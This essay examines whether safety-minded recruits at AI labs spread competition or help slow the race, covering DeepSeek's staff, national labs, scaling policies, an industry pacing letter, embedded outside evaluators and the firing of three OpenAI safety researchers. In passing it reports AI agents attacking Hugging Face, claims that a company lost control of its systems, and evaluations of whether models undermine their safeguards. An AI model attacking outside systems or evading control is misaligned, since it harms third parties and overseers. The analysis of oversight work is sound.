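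Even these figures may overstate the American connection. The listed affiliations include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and an organisation for infants and toddlers, all unlikely places for a language-model engineer to work. Zegart and Johnston took the careers from OpenAlex, a database that infers which papers belong to which author. Its records may well mix up some DeepSeek staff with other people of the same name. For example, they show a Wenfeng Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States. DeepSeek's founder has that name, but according to his published biographies, he studied and built his career in China. If such mix-ups are common, the home-grown share is higher than 54 percent.

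But not all the authors are researchers. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model credited 148 people in research and engineering, 30 who labelled data and 17 in business and compliance. Someone who labelled data may never have had a reason to go abroad. The 31 people who worked on every paper are a better guide to the core team. In the 2025 study, half of those whose careers are known had spent time outside China.

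DeepSeek also learned from foreign labs without hiring their staff. When it released R1, it published smaller versions built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone could download. American labs had published many of the underlying ideas. So a rival can emerge without hiring from frontier labs, although DeepSeek would probably have taken longer if those labs had kept their papers and models private.

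More Chinese researchers now build their whole careers at home. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports a Carnegie China study in which the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. This is reportedly because Chinese researchers increasingly choose to stay, not because large numbers have returned. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University told the Financial Times that the share of the university's engineering graduates applying for American doctorates had fallen from about half before the pandemic to about a fifth.

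This is the strongest evidence against the claim that sending safety-minded people into AI labs creates competitors in more places. If China can train most of a leading lab's staff itself, keeping safety-minded people out of American labs wouldn't have prevented DeepSeek. It would also limit what the United States could achieve by persuading every Chinese researcher already there to stay.

### What a new place adds to a race

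A lab in a new country has all the effects that another lab in San Francisco would have, and it may also give another government a reason to want its own side to win.

Britain has started to acquire such an interest. In the speech *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, technology secretary Kendall (2026) calls AI "non-negotiable for our national security" and says Britain must therefore make AI, not just use it. Kendall used the speech to launch a £500 million fund for British AI companies, and the fund then invested in Ineffable. Josephine Kant, who runs the fund's investments, told Computer Weekly (*Government funds self-learning AI company*) that ambitious founders should "never have to choose" between their goals and their home.

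The government won't disclose how much it invested, but the fund usually invests between £1 million and £10 million. Even £10 million would be only about 1 percent of what Ineffable had raised. The fund also offers companies up to a million hours of computing on AI chips, enough to run about 114 chips for a year, according to UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*. Silver had left DeepMind before the fund opened, so the fund didn't create his company, but its investment made the government a shareholder in a lab that it might one day need to restrain.

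France provides better evidence that a local lab can affect what a government wants. In November 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral, a French lab then about seven months old, had lobbied for lighter rules. One of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who owned shares in the company. The final law kept binding duties for general-purpose models but exempted open models from some of them.

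The episode shows how a young company far from the frontier could give a large country a reason to resist safety rules, although France might have taken the same position to protect labs it only hoped to have, and Germany had its own language-model company. France has continued to support local labs. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the French economy ministry added AMI Labs to an official list of the country's 40 most innovative start-ups.

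Abiri argues that many governments now think this way and treat safety rules as something to sacrifice to stay ahead of rival countries. When the US Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. Congress didn't adopt the ban. Abiri thinks the argument is mistaken because AI capabilities spread too fast for any lead to last, but it can influence governments even if it is wrong.

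Governments can also push for safety. In the same speech, Kendall praised Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. Britain set up the institute before Ineffable existed, so a government can want both a national lab and an understanding of the risks. A country with its own lab has more expertise to draw on when it writes rules, and it has something to offer other countries in return for restraint. Without a lab, it would give up little by calling for a global slowdown, but it couldn't contribute much to one.

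Differences between countries' laws matter less when labs sell their products worldwide. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including companies in California. But a rule about sales can't stop a foreign lab from training a dangerous system and using it only inside the company. To prevent that, a government needs power over the lab itself, its chips or its investors. A founder's choice of city therefore matters somewhat for safety, even if the lab sells to the same customers as its competitors.

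Distance may also weaken the friendships that help rivals trust each other. In the 2013 racing model, when labs' capabilities are public, doubling the enmity between labs can halve the leader's safety, and a foreign rival probably attracts more enmity than a local one. But people who move often keep their old contacts. Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale found that when an inventor moved away, people in the old city went on using the inventor's new ideas about 50 percent more than if the inventor had never lived there. Returnees may therefore be among the few people both sides trust, unless their governments treat those contacts as a security threat.

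A new place can also hold a lab back. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States has a major advantage over China in access to advanced chips, and Ineffable relies on Google for computing power. A lab that never gets close to the leaders adds little competitive pressure directly, but it may still give its government a reason to oppose safety rules. For European labs, this political effect could be larger than the technical one.

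### What these labs owe to safety-minded recruits

None of the founders and returnees above seems to have moved out of fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Silver believes that models trained on human text can't reach superintelligence, and wants to build it another way. LeCun also left over a technical disagreement, and has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. When AMI's chief executive talks about safety, he means reliable systems for factories and hospitals. Sakana and Mistral didn't present themselves as alternatives to careless rivals either.

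Conjecture is an exception, and a clear case of people starting a company outside the United States because they were concerned about AI. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in 2022 to work on aligning AI, and planned to pay for the research by selling products. Its early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, who also invested in Anthropic, and Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

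Conjecture is a weak example of the geographic claim, though. None of its three founders came from a frontier lab, so they weren't taking a leading company's know-how to a new city. DeepMind had also already been in London for more than a decade. Conjecture's products don't seem to have come anywhere near the frontier, and Leahy became better known for urging governments to limit the development of powerful AI, which a critic of racing would presumably welcome.

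Before Conjecture, Leahy and Black helped start EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built open models similar to GPT-3. Leahy argued in 2021 that releasing such models would let safety researchers outside the big companies study them. The group also published its training data and code, which developers in any country could use. In this case, people who cared about safety probably spread more know-how by publishing through EleutherAI than by opening Conjecture in London.

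The indirect connections are stronger. Silver, his four colleagues and Mensch all gained some of their experience at DeepMind, a lab that people worried about AI helped to fund. Yao Shunyu and Xu Jiang worked at OpenAI, whose founders were partly motivated by concern about who would control AI. If those two labs had not existed, Paris, London and Shenzhen might have had fewer people ready to found a company. But Google or a university would probably have employed many of the same researchers, and some of them would have gone home anyway.

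A lab founded for safety can also lose foreign staff because of what it says about the AI race. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who is not the Tencent researcher of the same name, left Anthropic in 2025. He said a large part of his reason was that he objected to the company's description of China as an adversarial nation. He joined Google DeepMind rather than going back to China.

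## What safety-minded staff do to slow the race

Cale's objection leaves out a possible benefit of spreading safety-minded people across rival labs. If people in every leading lab share the same fears and trust one another, the labs may find it easier to hold back together. Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours survey thought this kind of trust mattered more than anything else people could affect.

### Good faith among the first few labs

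Expert 11 thinks the danger depends mainly on whether the first two to five labs to develop transformative AI can deal with each other and the public in good faith. They would need enough trust to agree on and enforce norms that keep many smaller labs from forming and doing something rash. Expert 11 counts rash attempts to reduce the risk among the dangers, so the concern also applies to founders who start labs out of fear.

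80,000 Hours published Expert 11's rough test for whether to do capabilities work at a large lab. The job is probably justified if a recruit, without deceiving anyone, lowers by 1 percent one lab's estimate of the chance that another lab would betray it after reaching transformative AI first. A contribution of 0.1 percent might be too small, and 10 percent is more than enough. People who can't tell whether they are building trust should probably stay out of capabilities research. Anyone with an idea that would bring AGI forward by six months should probably keep it from their employer.

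Expert 11 didn't explain these thresholds, but an invented example makes them look reasonable. Suppose a lab will join a one-year pause only if its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat falls to a certain level, and the estimate is now equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percentage points above that level. Lowering the estimate by one point then has a 1 percent chance of bringing about the pause, for an average delay of about 88 hours. Expert 8's comparison of one recruit with about 6,000 researchers implies that the recruit brings dangerous AI about 15 hours closer, if it is ten years away. Lowering the estimate by a tenth of a point would add an average delay of only about 9 hours, which is too little to offset that speedup.

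The example favors the case for recruits, because it assumes that someone has proposed a pause and that both labs would stick to it. Shared concern about safety can also destroy trust. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they no longer trusted Altman, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose staff have the most history in common, are now fierce competitors.

Investors have funded dozens of new labs since 2024, often with help from large companies such as Alphabet and Nvidia, despite Expert 11's hope of keeping small labs from forming. An agreement among the big labs to keep newcomers out would probably break competition law, so governments would have to impose any such limit.

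### Promises about when to stop

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. In such a policy, a lab names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. It commits to testing its models for them and to strengthening its safeguards before further developing or deploying a model that has them. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

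This is probably the clearest case of one lab's caution spreading to others, and people who moved between organisations helped bring it about. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who had both worked on safety at OpenAI, ran the research group that helped develop the idea. Part of that group later became METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

Government action can explain much of the timing, though. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading labs to set out their safety policies. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to have one.

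The policies cost little at first, because no model had reached the levels that called for expensive safeguards. Some of Anthropic's later precautions were costly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, relays precautions that Amodei listed in the company's defence, including filtering biology questions aggressively, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them.

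Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. In February 2026, the company rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt the company, along with its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

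OpenAI had moved in the same direction earlier, saying in April 2025 that it might loosen its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both companies made their caution depend on what competitors do, though that doesn't show that Anthropic was copying OpenAI. If worried staff can't persuade their own lab to hold back alone, they need a way to get the labs to hold back at the same time.

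OpenAI's 2018 charter seems to offer a way to slow the race. It promises that OpenAI will help a careful rival that is close to AGI instead of competing with it. OpenAI seems never to have used this clause. It may have come closest in November 2023, when the directors who had just fired Altman reportedly approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic. He declined, and the directors had fired Altman for reasons unrelated to the clause.

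OpenAI can easily avoid the clause because it decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success. The clause also never applies while OpenAI believes it is ahead. Under Anthropic's new policy, by contrast, Anthropic might still pause if it were far ahead. So if Anthropic gained a large lead and OpenAI admitted it, both promises could take effect and the race between the two might end. Neither promise applies when the labs are level, which is when labs are least careful in the 2013 model with public capabilities.

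### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing development so that safety can catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

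Wang later counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of frontier lab employees, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

The letter is the best evidence that having worried people in many labs helps. If everyone who signed had worked at one company, its rivals could have dismissed the letter as an attempt to hold them back. Because the signatories came from competing companies, each lab could see that people at the others were worried too, and a lab needs that kind of knowledge before it can believe that a rival would also stop.

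The letter required almost nothing of the companies. Its signatories asked the US government to pace development, so a company could endorse the letter and carry on at full speed until the government acted. So far the government has refused. Axios reports that in September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A limit that applied to everyone might also help the leading companies commercially by protecting their position.

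The accident explains the letter's timing better than the presence of worried staff does, since many of them had been worried for years without producing anything on this scale. Career advice may not explain most of the signatures either. The hand count of nine safety fellowships described earlier covered only about 650 people, so even if all of them had worked at labs and signed, they would have made up less than half of the signatories. Some of the others may have followed the advice without doing a fellowship, but a serious accident could also have alarmed many engineers who had never heard of 80,000 Hours. The safety community's contribution may have been the letter's organisers and its central idea.

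### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", and PBS reports that he thinks the two companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

Coxon's experience is some evidence against Expert 11's argument, because he had seen both of the labs where worried staff should have had the most influence and thought they were racing anyway. He also resembles the recruits in Cale's objection, because he was worried and had done research for two rival teams.

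His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, partly agreed with him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. But he thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. The two shared much the same fear but drew different conclusions about whether to work there.

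Coxon may have done more to slow the race by leaving than he could have done by staying. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. People probably listened because Coxon had worked at both companies, which gave him influence that an outside critic would have lacked. But this benefit depends on a recruit being willing to quit publicly, and very few departures get this much attention.

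### Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment, and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

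Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company also supported the call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Since then the labs have made visible progress on evaluators, but they don't seem to have agreed on any limit to the pace of development.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team's six members received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes. It can remove certain kinds of information, such as details of how its models are built, but METR may describe the kind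 of information removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

METR had already been studying Anthropic under a separate arrangement, and its results came out on 5 November. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many tests. METR thought AI had caused most of the increase. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

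Most of the period METR measured came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. But one of the unreleased models METR studied finished training in September or October, which suggests the company didn't stop.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold already. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and thought Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Under the 2023 version of the policy, the question would have been whether Anthropic had to pause, but Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and is no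 longer committed to stopping on its own.

Anthropic took a commercial risk by letting METR publish this shortly before its share offering. The offering still raised $81 billion, so the damage can't have been large.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but rivals who want to know whether Anthropic is slowing down need some of the same information that would help them catch up, so the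 race limits how much outside evaluators can do to build trust.

### How far OpenAI matched the commitment

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the safeguards meant to control them.

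These evaluators can see internal models, training data and monitoring records, but they have much less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. They can't publish what they learn in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it some other way, although they can say when OpenAI has refused.

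OpenAI says there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they break Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention the promise and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

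The White House Accord is one of several explanations that have little to do with safety-minded staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI at about the same time, citing 80 incidents in which the state says the company lost control of its systems. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to look responsible. OpenAI may also prefer to have evaluators whose access it can limit, rather than ones the law imposes. The New York legislator Alex Bores has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

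But accidents and lawsuits can't explain all of this cooperation, because some of it began earlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, months before the attack on Hugging Face. By the summer, METR had experience with all four companies and contacts inside them. The accidents probably made the labs more willing to open up, but safety-minded people inside and outside the labs had already worked out what that might involve.

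### The people who made the connections

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face and revealed its scale. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get it removed.

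OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It says the three safety researchers it fired each broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. It called the matter a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The public statements don't settle who is right. The researchers say the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because people still at the company can't be sure which conversations are safe.

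An observer quoted by Mowshowitz said the three had been central to the pacing letter, the Hugging Face investigation and an effort to agree on a standard for monitoring AI across labs. If so, a few people did much of the work of connecting the labs, just as a few top researchers may produce much of the progress in capabilities. One company can then undo a lot of the work of connecting labs by dismissing three people, and an average recruit who joins a lab to build trust between rivals may achieve very little.

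Some of this work doesn't require a job at a lab. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. Korbak was then at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, though their co-authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Evaluators at METR can work with several rivals without making any of their models more capable, provided they don't pass one lab's methods to another.

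Outsiders still need employees who will talk to them. Von Arx said that these conversations help evaluators find their blind spots, and Korbak filled this role for METR at OpenAI. Safety-minded staff are more likely than others to volunteer for it. This is a better reason to have them in every major lab than the hope that they will change the company's strategy. But it applies to only a few dozen people in safety and security jobs, and hardly at all to engineers who train the next model.
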